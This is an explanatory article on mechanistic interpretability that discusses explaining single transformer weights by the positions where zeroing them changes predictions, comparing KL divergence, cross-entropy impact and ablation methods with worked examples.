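# Explaining single transformer weights by where removing them changes predictions

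## Weights, predictions and ablation: the background

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind today's language models. At every point in a text, it assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. Those probabilities depend on the text and on the model's weights, which are numbers adjusted during training and fixed afterward. Models range in size from millions of weights to many billions. Engineers design the training procedure but don't set the weights by hand, and nobody can say what most of them are for.

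In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define the field as the study of a model's internal computations, meaning its parameters and the values they produce, in relation to its behaviour. Most work in the field explains parts of a model much larger than a weight. One recent proposal is to explain a single weight by describing the inputs on which the model's predictions change when that weight is removed.

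### From a token to a prediction

A competent model continues the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token in its context is one position, and at each position the model predicts the next token from the current token and the ones before it. The last token here is "to".

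The model first looks up "to" in the embedding matrix, a table with one row of *d* numbers for every token in the vocabulary. That row is the starting value of the residual stream at this position, a list of *d* numbers that every later part of the model reads from and adds to. Each of the *d* places in the list is a residual channel. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. At any depth, it is the sum of the embedding and whatever the layers have written so far.

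Each layer then adds to the stream twice, first through attention, which moves information between positions. An attention head divides its attention among the current and earlier positions, in shares that sum to one, and adds a mix of information from those positions, weighted by their shares, to the current stream. At "to", a head might put most of its attention on "Mary" and copy over information about that name.

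The second addition comes from the multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which works on one position at a time. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, with *x* for the residual stream written as a row of *d* numbers, the MLP computes

$$n = g(x\,W_{\text{in}}), \qquad \text{output} = n\,W_{\text{out}}.$$

The matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ has one row per residual channel and one column per neuron. The function *g* acts on each number separately. A common choice, ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others alone. The entries of *n* are the activations of the neurons, and $W_{\text{out}}$ carries them back into the stream. (The formula leaves out constant offsets, and a rescaling step called layer normalisation that comes before each block.) For a single neuron *j*, the first half of the formula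 reads

$$n_j = g\Big(\sum_i x_i\,W_{\text{in}}[i,j]\Big).$$

A weight here is one entry of such a matrix. $W_{\text{in}}[207, 863]$ connects residual channel 207 to neuron 863, and it enters the computation only through the product $x_{207} \times W_{\text{in}}[207, 863]$ in that neuron's sum. If the weight is 0.5, it adds 1 to the sum where channel 207 is 2 and nothing where the channel is 0. Even adding 1 may not change the neuron's output. If the other terms sum to −3, the weight raises the total to −2, and ReLU turns both values into zero. The weight's effect therefore varies by position and has to be checked at each one.

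After the last layer, one more matrix, the unembedding, converts the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_m e^{z_m}}.$$

Elhage, Nanda and their co-authors wrote that the MLP matrices hold two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and that their own analysis had made little progress on these matrices.

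### Cross-entropy and KL divergence

Two quantities describe how good a prediction is and how far it has moved. The cross-entropy loss at a position is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Training pushes the average of this loss down. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, compares two whole probability distributions, *p* and *q*:

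$$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_k p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{q_k}.$$

Both are measured in nats when we use natural logarithms. Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, and removing a weight changed the prediction after "gave a drink to" as follows.

| Next token | Probability, original model | Probability, weight removed | Change in loss if this token comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | 0.7 | 0.5 | +0.336 |
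| John | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.405 |
| the | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.693 |

If the text continues with "Mary", the loss rises from 0.357 to 0.693 nats. The KL is the average of the last column, weighted by the original probabilities, which is 0.7 × 0.336 − 0.2 × 0.405 − 0.1 × 0.693, or about 0.085 nats. This is the expected rise in loss if the original model's probabilities were exactly right.

KL divergence and the change in loss can give different results. KL compares the two predicted distributions without regard to the actual next token, and it is positive unless they are identical. The change in loss depends on the actual next token and can be positive or negative. If the sentence had ended "gave a drink to the dog", removing the weight would have improved the prediction. Over a large body of text, such gains and losses can cancel in the average loss, while KL is still positive at each position where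 the prediction changed.

### Ablation as a causal test

Ablation means removing a part's contribution and rerunning the model. It tests whether the part affects the output, which observation alone can't show. A neuron may be active whenever the text contains a number, even if no later part of the model uses that activity. Ferrando and colleagues describe the transformer as a causal graph whose nodes are computations. The experimenter sets one node to a chosen value, runs everything after it as usual and measures the change in the output, often as a KL divergence.

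Zero, the obvious replacement for an ablated component's output, is arbitrary, as Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) point out in *Interpretability in the Wild*. Later parts of a model may rely on the component's average output as a constant offset, which zeroing removes along with the information. They got noisy results with zeroing, so they substituted the component's average over a reference set of sentences. A wider worry, raised in the primer, is that a crude ablation pushes the model into internal states that no real text produces.

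Setting a single weight to zero disturbs the model far less than silencing an attention head, because it removes only one product from one sum. The objection still applies on a smaller scale. If channel 207 is close to 2 at every position, zeroing $W_{\text{in}}[207, 863]$ shifts the input to neuron 863 by about the same amount everywhere, in addition to removing any effect the weight had at particular positions.

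An ablation that changes little also doesn't prove that the model wasn't using the removed part, because other parts may take over its job. Wang and colleagues found attention heads in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, that took over a job only when the heads that normally did it were ablated.

### Circuits, and the narrow tasks they come from

Researchers have mostly used ablation to find circuits. A circuit is a part of the model's computational graph that accounts for some behaviour. The graph's nodes are components such as heads or neurons, and its edges are the flow of information between them. The standard example is from Wang and colleagues, who also introduced the Mary-and-John sentence. They generated many such sentences from 15 templates, filling in random names, places and objects. GPT-2 small preferred the right name in 99.3% of 100,000 sentences. They traced this behaviour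 to 26 attention heads, which together find the names, discard the one that occurs twice and output the one that is left. To ablate a head, they replaced its output with its average over similar sentences with three unrelated names. This kept the information about grammar but removed the information about who had already been mentioned.

Such an experiment is possible because the task is narrow, with a right answer, a natural control condition and a clean measure of success. Barez and colleagues say that in work of this kind, a dataset of queries defines the capability, and a circuit succeeds if it recovers the model's performance on that dataset. (A second line of work traces the computation behind one particular input, which is narrower still.) But the finding is then limited to that dataset. Chris Olah, who co-wrote the 2021 framework paper, noted this limit of the Mary-and-John circuit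 in a 2023 update. Wang and colleagues had already met a version of the problem, because some of their 26 heads were of a type known for continuing repeated sequences but served another purpose here.

The gap is easiest to see in circuits drawn at the level of single weights. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models in which nearly all weights are exactly zero, and counted each nonzero weight as one edge. They looked for circuits on 20 hand-made Python tasks. One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, and the core of the circuit they found consists of two neurons and two attention channels. Those four components have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine. The other 32 may serve other behaviours or none, and we can't learn which from the quotation-mark circuit,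 even if it is accurate.

### Why single weights looked unreadable

Few researchers thought it promising to take an ordinary model's weights one at a time and ask what each does on all text. The first reason is that many neurons respond strongly to several unrelated things, which is called polysemanticity. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition, which also requires that changing the neuron's activation affect the model's behaviour on each of the unrelated concepts. A weight that feeds such a neuron is hard to interpret too, because it may contribute to any of the neuron's functions.

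The leading explanation is superposition. A feature is, roughly, a property of the input that the model represents, such as "this is a city name", and is usually thought to correspond to a direction in activation space. A space of *d* dimensions can hold only *d* directions at right angles to each other, but it can hold vastly more that are almost at right angles. A network can therefore store more features than it has dimensions if their directions overlap slightly.

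*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks can represent more features than they have dimensions. In one experiment, a network had to squeeze five features through two dimensions. When all the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it kept all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon. These five features interfere with each other. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so when one feature is fully on, each of its neighbours appears to be on at a strength of 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees), and the two farther features appear at −0.81. ReLU can remove the negative values. If features are rare enough,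 few of them are on together, and the remaining error adds little to the average loss.

The pentagon also shows how superposition affects individual weights. If the first feature points along the first dimension, the five features have the values 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31 in that dimension, so a weight on that dimension passes on a blend of all five. To pick out the second feature alone, a neuron needs two weights, one on each dimension, in the proportion 0.31 to 0.95. The two weights detect the feature together, and neither has a meaning by itself.

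It is uncertain how much of this carries over to real language models. The toy-model paper says it is very unclear what to generalise to real networks, and Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. They cite work in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

A second reason for doubt does not depend on superposition. Neurons are natural units of the computation because the function *g* acts on each one separately, but residual channels are not. As the 2021 framework paper observes, one could rotate the whole residual stream, adjust every matrix that touches it to match, and get a model with identical behaviour, even though almost every entry of $W_{\text{in}}$ would change. In an ordinary model, "channel 207" is therefore close to an arbitrary label, and so is one end of every weight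 attached to it. Forcing most weights to zero weakens this argument, because a generic rotation would make those weights nonzero again.

One can test whether a single weight has a describable job without choosing a behaviour in advance. The method is to set the weight to zero, run the model on text like its training data, and find the positions where the predictions change. The next step is to see whether a person can describe in a line or two what those positions have in common, and whether the description holds on fresh text. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, preprint, July 2026) applies this test to weights from two sparse and two ordinary transformers, including $W_{\text{in}}[207, 863]$.

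## What it means to explain one weight globally

In the sparse Python model that Gao and colleagues trained, one MLP weight, $W_{\text{in}}[690, 1203]$, matters mainly at the words "import" and "from". Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim had a language model write a rule for the positions where zeroing this weight changes the predictions. The rule is one line of code that checks whether the current token is either word. Restoring the weight only at those tokens undid practically the whole effect on the loss, while restoring it everywhere else undid practically none.

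Such a rule is a global explanation of a weight. For any position in the training distribution, it answers whether the weight matters there. The training distribution is the full range of text that the model learned from, with each kind of text as common as it was in training. Let *s* be a position together with the tokens around it, *p* the original prediction and $p_{w=0}$ the prediction with the weight zeroed. An ideal rule *f* would satisfy

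$$f(s) = \text{true} \quad\text{exactly when}\quad D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,p_{w=0}(\cdot\mid s)\big) > \varepsilon,$$

where ε is a small cut-off. Real rules only approximate this, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim grade each rule by how much of the weight's effect it accounts for. The rule also has to be short and selective. A list of every affected position would be perfectly accurate and explain nothing, and a rule that is true everywhere would never miss an effect.

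### Circuits, neuron labels and vocabulary projection

Describing a weight's role in a circuit is narrower than explaining the weight globally. Knowing that a weight belongs to the quotation-mark circuit, for example, doesn't tell us what it does on other text. In a post about the sparse models, Gao called their circuits "global rather than datapoint dependent", but "global" there means that one circuit covers every example of a single task, whereas other methods draw a new circuit for each prompt.

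Labels for neurons cover all text, but they describe when the neuron is active. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim give the example of a neuron in a sparse model of simple stories that is most active on words like "announced" and "whispered", so the obvious label is "speech verbs". But some of its input weights matter at "thought" and "believed", where they lower its activation. The label leaves these weights out because it describes the sum of all the inputs, where their effect appears only as an absence of activity.

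*Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (Dar, Geva and colleagues, 2022) also translates weights into words without running the model. A neuron's incoming weights form a column of $W_{\text{in}}$, a list of *d* numbers like the residual stream. Multiplying that list by the embedding matrix gives one score for every token in the vocabulary, and the highest-scoring tokens suggest what the neuron responds to. The same method turns an attention head's matrices into tables of token pairs. When Dar and colleagues trained GPT-2 further to judge the sentiment of film reviews and projected the changes in its weights onto the vocabulary, they got words that express opinions about films.

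The method needs no text, so its results don't depend on a sample. In exchange, it ignores layer normalisation and constant offsets, and a person reads only the top few of some 50,000 tokens. It also breaks down for a single weight. Write *E* for the embedding matrix, arranged with one row per residual channel, and take a list *v* that is zero except for the value *w* in place 207. Then

$$vE = w \cdot E[207, :].$$

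The value *w* only rescales the scores, so every positive weight attached to channel 207 gives the same ranking of words, whichever neuron it leads to, and every negative weight reverses it. Vocabulary projection can describe columns and matrices, but it can't distinguish $W_{\text{in}}[207, 863]$ from other weights on the same channel. A list of words also doesn't specify the positions where a weight changes a prediction.

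### Why a narrow task can mislead

The case for using all text comes mostly from studies of attention heads. *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer* describes how a small model predicts argument names that recur in a function's documentation. Head 1.4 in that circuit attended to the last few tokens in some parts of the prompt, but elsewhere it continued a repeated sequence by finding an earlier copy of the current token and attending to the token that followed it.

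A follow-up examined the head on 5,000 prompts from the model's own training data, a mix of web text and code, which gave about 5 million attention patterns. The head did more than the docstring task had shown. It often attended from a line break to an earlier line break with deeper indentation, and a large share of its patterns fitted none of the categories. To check that these behaviours matter, the experimenters wrote prompts for three of them and forced the head to attend only to the start-of-text token at the relevant position. This removes any information the head would have taken from other tokens.

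| What head 1.4 does at the tested position | Prompts | Right token ranked first | Average probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continues a repeated sequence | 120 | 93% → 25% | 0.28 → 0.09 |
| Attends to an earlier, deeper indentation | 50 | 100% → 4% | 0.55 → 0.11 |
| Attends to the last few tokens | 50 | 100% → 80% | 0.87 → 0.40 |

Disabling the head at other positions in these prompts made little difference. Someone who studied only the indentation prompts would have strong causal evidence for an account of the head that leaves out most of what it does.

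Larger models have such heads too. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a head in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier work had described as measuring the width of a line of text. On general text, it also links the two halves of a year (the model splits 1776 into "1" and "776") and the pieces of long words. Another head was known for picking the answer to multiple-choice questions, but this appears to be a special case of a more general function, finding the content that the model is about to repeat.

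A narrow task can even make a useful part look harmful. Several studies of GPT-2 small had found attention heads that pushed against the right answer. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied one of them on general web text. After "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love" because the word has just occurred. The head lowers that prediction, which makes "war" more likely. This improves the model's predictions on most text, but on a task whose right answer is a repeated name, the head looks harmful because it makes that answer less likely.

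Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim cite head 1.4 to support their claim that a single weight can serve many circuits. The inference is plausible but indirect, because a head contains thousands of weights, and a head with three functions could be made of weights that each have only one.

### The argument for explaining a weight by a rule

The reasoning behind a global explanation runs as follows.

1. A weight's function shows in its effect on the model's outputs.
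2. Setting the weight to zero reveals that effect.
3. The positions where the effect occurs share a short rule.
4. Therefore, the rule explains the weight.

Experiments must test whether the affected positions share a short rule. The answer varies from weight to weight and depends on what the rules can express. The other steps must be justified by argument.

If zeroing a weight changed no prediction on any text, it would be odd to say the weight had a function, although nobody can check all text. But a weight can affect predictions without being useful. KL divergence measures any change in the predictions, whether it makes them better or worse. A weight that slightly corrupts the predictions after every comma has an effect, and a rule could describe that effect accurately, but "function" would be the wrong word for it. An accurate rule therefore shows where a weight has effects, but we also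 need to know that those effects help before we call them its function.

Ablation can hide an effect because other parts of the model may compensate. McDougall and colleagues traced some of this compensation in the Mary-and-John task. When they disabled the three heads that copy the right name, two copy-suppressing heads stopped suppressing that name because it was no longer being copied, which accounts for 39% of the compensation. The same could happen on a smaller scale when a single weight is removed, and weights that perform a function jointly may each appear to have no effect when removed alone.

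### From "when" to "what"

Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion may be too strong. The rule for $W_{\text{in}}[690, 1203]$ gives the positions where the weight matters, but not its effect there. The weight might make a module name more likely after "import", make a line break less likely, or do something else, and two weights with opposite effects could share this rule.

We know that the weight only feeds channel 690 into neuron 1203, but we don't know what channel 690 carries or how later layers use the neuron. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim concede this gap in their limitations section, where they write that their measurements show "*when* a weight is active, not what it computes once active". They are less careful in their abstract, where they claim descriptions that identify "what the weight is used for".

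Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, show how wide this gap can be. They applied the methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64 that engineers understand completely. Their simulation of all 3,510 transistors could run three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They broke each transistor in turn by forcing it permanently on, and recorded whether each game still drew its first frame.

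Breaking any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Another 200 transistors were necessary for two games and 186 for only one, while breaking any of the other 1,565 made no difference. (These counts add up to 3,511, one more than the chip has.) The transistors implement simple operations such as adding two digits, and a game fails if it happens to need an operation in a way that the damage disrupts. Jonas and Kording therefore call it "grossly misleading" to conclude that some of the 186 are Donkey Kong transistors.

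"This transistor matters in Donkey Kong" has the same form as "this weight matters at *import*". The transistor claim is causal and accurate, but it is wrong as an account of the transistor's job. Checking it on fresh data of the same kind would not expose the problem, because that would mean booting the same three games again. The simulated processor is deterministic, so the claim would pass every time.

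The comparison is somewhat unfair to the weight rules, though, because the transistor experiment recorded only one yes or no per game, while Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim record an effect at every position in a large body of text. The equivalent for the chip would be a log of every instruction during which a broken transistor changed the result. For a transistor in the adder, the log might list only additions that carry a digit, and an engineer could guess the transistor's job from that. Jonas and Kording make a similar point when they say that such experiments would be far more meaningful if the experimenter could control exactly which code the processor was executing. They conclude that one should isolate single behaviours, which sounds like an argument for narrow tasks, but recording effects at each position achieves some of the same separation without choosing a task in advance.

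Finer resolution makes the guess better, but it remains a guess. In *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, a parable about the same problem, a researcher examines computers damaged by hammer blows and correctly concludes that the video card is necessary for displaying video, but she still doesn't know how the computer works.

An explanation of "what" has to meet a different standard. One that Jonas and Kording discuss is replacement: we understand a part if we can describe its inputs, transformation and outputs so well that a synthetic part could take its place. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, try this with attention heads. A language model writes short Python programs that predict, from the text alone, where a head will attend, and the experimenters then put the program's attention pattern in place of the head's own. Replacing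 a quarter of the heads raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by as little as 16% on average. (Some of that success is cheap. In one of the models, TinyLlama, silencing those heads altogether did about as little harm.)

The test of a weight rule is weaker in this respect because it switches the original weight on where the rule is true and off where it is false. The weight's effect on predictions still comes from the model rather than from the rule.

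McDougall and colleagues, by contrast, can state what their head does. When they removed everything from it except copy suppression, they preserved 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions. But they write that they can't explain precisely when, or how strongly, the head acts in different contexts. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim explain both what one weight in the string-closing circuit does and where it does it. The weight makes a closing quotation mark less likely at positions still inside an open string. The rule about positions covers only where this happens, and the effect on the quotation mark comes from looking at which probabilities changed.

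### A "when" rule can still be wrong

The best defence of these rules is that they can be tested and found wrong. A rule that is true only at "import" and "from" predicts, for every position in every Python file, whether the weight matters there. If the weight turns out to matter at "return", or not to matter at "from", the rule is wrong to that extent, and a computer can detect this without human judgement.

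Richer accounts often lack this property. Luger and colleagues think their answer-selection head probably has a single function, but they note that they can't confirm this without a description precise enough to test against every example in the dataset. Their line-width head shows why such checks are worthwhile. When they tried the years one by one, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986, although everything they had seen before suggested that it joined the halves of any year from 1000 to 1999.

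A modest rule that has survived an attempt to refute it seems a better starting point than an ambitious explanation that nobody can test. The rule also makes it easier to investigate what $W_{\text{in}}[690, 1203]$ computes, because we now know which two words to look at.

### Relative to which text?

"Global" means across the training distribution, which is much narrower than all possible text. The word "from" usually starts an import in a Python file but is an ordinary preposition in an English story. The rule would still apply in the story, but we have no reason to expect the weight to matter there. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim leave open whether their rules hold for other kinds of text.

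For the Python model, even the training distribution is an approximation. Its training data is not public, so CodeParrot, another collection of Python code, stands in for it. The model's average loss was 2.34 nats on CodeParrot, 3.70 on English stories and 4.50 on French Wikipedia. CodeParrot is therefore the closest of the three to the original data, but some constructions may be more or less common in it.

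The scores are averages over a corpus, so a weight that is vital on one page in a million will look unimportant, and a rule that ignores that page can still score well. Luger and colleagues found a similar problem with the answer-selection head. Multiple-choice questions are rare in general text, and none of the head's strongest examples there contained one. Those examples would therefore have revealed little about how the model answers such questions.

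McDougall and colleagues argue that knowing a mechanism helps because it lets us predict behaviour on inputs unlike those in training. A list of positions doesn't let us do this. If Python gained a new keyword for loading modules, the rule for $W_{\text{in}}[690, 1203]$ would be false at that keyword, whether or not the weight mattered there. To predict the weight's effect, we would have to know what channel 690 carries.

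## Measuring whether a weight matters

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim measure the effect of zeroing a weight in two ways. One is the KL divergence at each position, which shows where the weight changes the predictions. The other is the weight's cross-entropy impact,

$$\Delta\text{CE} = \text{CE}_{w=0} - \text{CE}_0,$$

which is the average loss over the whole text without the weight, minus the average loss with it. They use ΔCE as the measure of the weight's overall importance. For $W_{\text{in}}[690, 1203]$, the weight that matters at "import" and "from", ΔCE is 0.00042 nats in size, against an average loss of 2.34. That is a large value for a single weight. Across the four models, ΔCE ranges in size from above 10⁻³ to below 10⁻⁶.

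ΔCE and KL can disagree because gains and losses at different positions cancel in ΔCE but not in KL. A case that can be solved exactly shows how much they can differ.

### A weight that feeds one logit

Some weights affect only one logit, such as any entry of the unembedding matrix. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) studies virtual weights in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, and many of these also affect only one logit. A virtual weight is the direct linear effect of one interpretable unit on another, such as the effect of the current token on the score of a possible next token. It is calculated by multiplying the model's matrices along the path between the two units.

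Suppose such a weight *w* receives the input *s*, so it adds *sw* to logit $z_j$. If *t* is the token that actually comes next, the loss is $\ln Z - z_t$, where $Z = \sum_k e^{z_k}$. Removing the weight multiplies one term of *Z*, namely $e^{z_j}$, by $e^{-sw}$. Since that term makes up a share $p_j$ of the total, the ratio of the new total to the old one is

$$\frac{Z'}{Z} = 1 - p_j\,(1 - e^{-sw}).$$

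The loss changes by the logarithm of this ratio. If *j* is itself the true next token, its own logit has also dropped by *sw*, which adds *sw* to the loss:

$$\Delta\ell = \begin{cases} \ln\!\big(1 - p_j(1 - e^{-sw})\big) + sw & \text{if } j \text{ is the true next token,} \\[4pt] \ln\!\big(1 - p_j(1 - e^{-sw})\big) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The KL divergence averages these two cases using the model's own probabilities, which gives

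$$D_{\text{KL}} = \ln\!\big(1 - p_j(1 - e^{-sw})\big) + p_j\,sw.$$

Suppose token *j* is "the" and, wherever the weight acts, it adds 1 to the logit of "the" and the model gives "the" a probability of 0.1. Removing the weight lowers that probability to 0.039 and raises every other probability by about 7%. The loss rises by 0.935 nats if the next token is "the" and falls by 0.065 nats otherwise. The KL is 0.035 nats at every such position, regardless of the next token.

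The average change in loss therefore depends on how often "the" really follows:

| How often "the" comes next | Mean KL | Mean change in loss when the weight is removed |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.035 | −0.035 |
| 6.5% | 0.035 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.035 | +0.035 |
| 20% | 0.035 | +0.135 |

At 6.5%, large losses at a few positions exactly offset small gains at the rest, so ΔCE is zero even though the weight affects the prediction at every position. At 3%, the model would do better without the weight. KL can't distinguish these cases.

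### When KL and loss agree

If "the" comes next a fraction *f* of the time, the mean change in loss exceeds the mean KL by

$$(f - p_j)\,sw.$$

The two are equal when *f* equals $p_j$, that is, when the token appears as often as the model predicts, in which case the model is called calibrated. So KL and loss agree on average only if the model is calibrated at the positions where the weight acts. Tokens given a 10% probability could appear 10% of the time overall but more or less often at those positions.

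Training pushes towards this kind of agreement. The derivative of the average loss with respect to *w* is the average of $s\,(p_j - 1)$ over positions where *j* comes next and $s\,p_j$ over the others. Training changes *w* until this average is close to zero. At exactly zero, the gap between mean KL and ΔCE disappears for that weight on the training text. In practice, training stops before that point, and Turner and colleagues report that their model's loss was still falling when they stopped. Training also doesn't bring the corresponding average close to zero for each of their virtual weights, because each is a product of matrices that thousands of other virtual weights share, so training can't adjust one of them alone.

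In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) compare the two measures for larger components and prefer KL, largely because it needs less text. A corpus contains only one next token at each position, while the model's prediction assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. If those probabilities are close to the truth, the KL at a position estimates the average change in loss over every token that could have come next. Li and Janson warn that this assumption may be unreasonable. Larger models have a cross-entropy more than 1 nat below GPT-2's, so GPT-2's predictions must be far from the truth. For a single weight, though, the condition is stricter than necessary, because predictions can be wrong at individual positions and still be right on average. For example, a model that predicted every token at its overall frequency would be far from the truth at almost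 every position, but its average probability for "the" would be correct.

The choice between ΔCE and KL also depends on whether we want to explain how a model achieves its performance, which ΔCE suits, or why it makes the predictions it does, which KL suits. Li and Janson imagine a model that computes a nearly optimal answer and then adds noise that changes its predictions without making them better or worse on average. An explanation that leaves out the noise is satisfactory for the first purpose but incomplete for the second. KL also works where no answer counts as correct. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026), for example, averages it over a model's responses to open-ended prompts to measure the impact of removing attention heads.

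Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim select a weight's positions by KL, evaluate the resulting rule by loss, and sort weights by the absolute value of ΔCE. This sorting would put a weight at the 6.5% balance point in the lowest importance category, even though it would have plenty of positions to describe. It would also rank a weight whose removal improves the model as highly as one whose removal damages it equally.

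### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues give each virtual weight two scores. Helpfulness is the mean change in loss when the weight is ablated, so it is ΔCE applied to a virtual weight. Effectiveness estimates the mean KL without rerunning the model for every weight.

The estimate starts from the weight's contribution to each logit, which they collect in a list *a*. Removing the weight subtracts *a* from the logits. KL is zero when nothing changes, and it can't go below zero, so it starts out flat. For small changes it grows with the square of the change:

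$$D_{\text{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,a^{T} F a, \qquad F = \text{diag}(p) - p\,p^{T}.$$

*F* is the Fisher information matrix of the softmax, which describes how sensitive the probabilities are to each logit. Effectiveness is the average of this expression over the corpus, $\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[a^{T}Fa]$. Multiplied out, it is simpler than it looks:

$$a^{T}Fa = \sum_k p_k a_k^2 - \Big(\sum_k p_k a_k\Big)^2.$$

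This is the variance of the contributions, with each token counted according to its probability. If a weight raised all logits equally, this variance would be zero, which is right because an equal shift doesn't change the softmax probabilities.

For a weight that feeds one logit, the estimate becomes $\tfrac{1}{2}\,p_j(1-p_j)(sw)^2$. In the example with "the", the estimate is 0.045 nats and the exact KL is 0.035. If the weight added 0.1 to the logit instead of 1, the estimate would be 0.00045 and the exact value 0.00044. The approximation is accurate for the small effects that most single weights have and rough for the largest ones.

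The factor $p_j(1-p_j)$ explains why a weight's size is a poor guide to its effect. If the rest of the model has already reduced a token's probability to one in a million, adding 1 to its logit changes the prediction by less than a millionth of a nat. Model components normally compete in this way. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) added up individual components' contributions to the predicted token's logit in eighteen models. The contributions against that token had a median total of seven times the net contribution in its favour.

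The formula is also cheap to compute. For a weight that feeds a logit, effectiveness is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[s^2\,p_j(1-p_j)\big],$$

and the average no longer involves *w*. Turner and colleagues could therefore score some 331 million virtual weights in a single pass over about 537 million tokens.

Weights that act inside the model take more care to measure. Removing a weight may turn on a learned feature that the weight was keeping off at a given position. A linear estimate would assign the weight no effect there, because small changes to the input of an inactive feature don't change its output. Turner and colleagues therefore recompute the feature's output without the weight and carry the difference through to the logits. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim instead zero the weight and rerun the model, which avoids approximation but requires a complete run over the text for each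 weight.

| Measure | What it compares | Can it be negative? |
|---|---|---|
| Per-position KL | the two predictions at one position | no |
| Effectiveness | the two predictions, by a quadratic estimate, averaged over a corpus | no |
| ΔCE | the average loss over a corpus with and without a weight | yes |
| Helpfulness | the same as ΔCE, for a virtual weight | yes |

### What replaces the removed part

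All four measures compare the model with a version of itself that lacks the weight, which can be built in more than one way. The value of a component such as an attention head can be replaced with zero (zero ablation) or with its average over a body of text (mean ablation). Li and Janson also consider resample ablation, which uses the component's value from a different, randomly chosen input. They propose optimal ablation, which uses a constant chosen to disturb the model's predictions least.

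They argue for the optimal constant by separating deletion, which a measure of importance should count, from spoofing, which it should not. Deletion is the loss of information the component carried about the input. Spoofing happens when the replacement value misleads later parts of the model. For example, a classifier with two possible inputs and two labels might rely entirely on one component. Without the component's information, it should give each label a probability of one half, for a loss of 0.693 nats. If we insert the component's value from the other input, the classifier becomes certain of the wrong label and the loss is infinite.

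The choice of ablation method makes a large difference for big components. Li and Janson ablated the attention heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John task. For the median component, the damage under optimal ablation was 11% of the damage under zero ablation, 18% of that under resampling and 33% of that under mean ablation. All these methods remove the same information, so most of that component's damage under zero ablation came from spoofing.

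For a single weight, the thing to replace is the product *ws*. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, split an attention head's output into its average and its deviation from the average, and the same split works here:

$$w\,s = w\,\bar{s} + w\,(s - \bar{s}),$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the mean of *s* over the corpus. The term $w\bar{s}$ is a constant that the weight adds everywhere, like a bias. The other term varies from position to position and is the only one that carries information about the text. Zero ablation removes both terms, while mean ablation leaves the constant in place.

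Take a weight of 0.5 and three hypothetical residual channels that could feed it:

| Values of the channel | Zero ablation removes | Mean ablation removes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 at every position | 1 everywhere | 0 everywhere |
| 2 at 95% of positions, 6 at 5% | 1 at most positions, 3 at the rest | −0.1 at most positions, 1.9 at the rest |
| 0 at 95% of positions, 4 at 5% | 0 at most positions, 2 at the rest | −0.1 at most positions, 1.9 at the rest |

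With the first channel, the weight acts as a pure bias, so replacing its contribution with the mean has no effect. With the second channel, zero ablation again disturbs every position, and a short rule for where the weight matters may be hard to find, but mean ablation reveals a clear pattern. With the third channel, zero ablation gives the cleaner result because it changes nothing where the channel is off, while mean ablation slightly disturbs those positions.

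The average squared disturbance puts the difference in general terms. If *s* has mean $\bar{s}$ and variance σ², it is

- $w^2(\sigma^2 + \bar{s}^2)$ under zero ablation,
- $w^2\sigma^2$ under mean ablation,
- $2w^2\sigma^2$ under resampling, since the original value and its replacement both vary.

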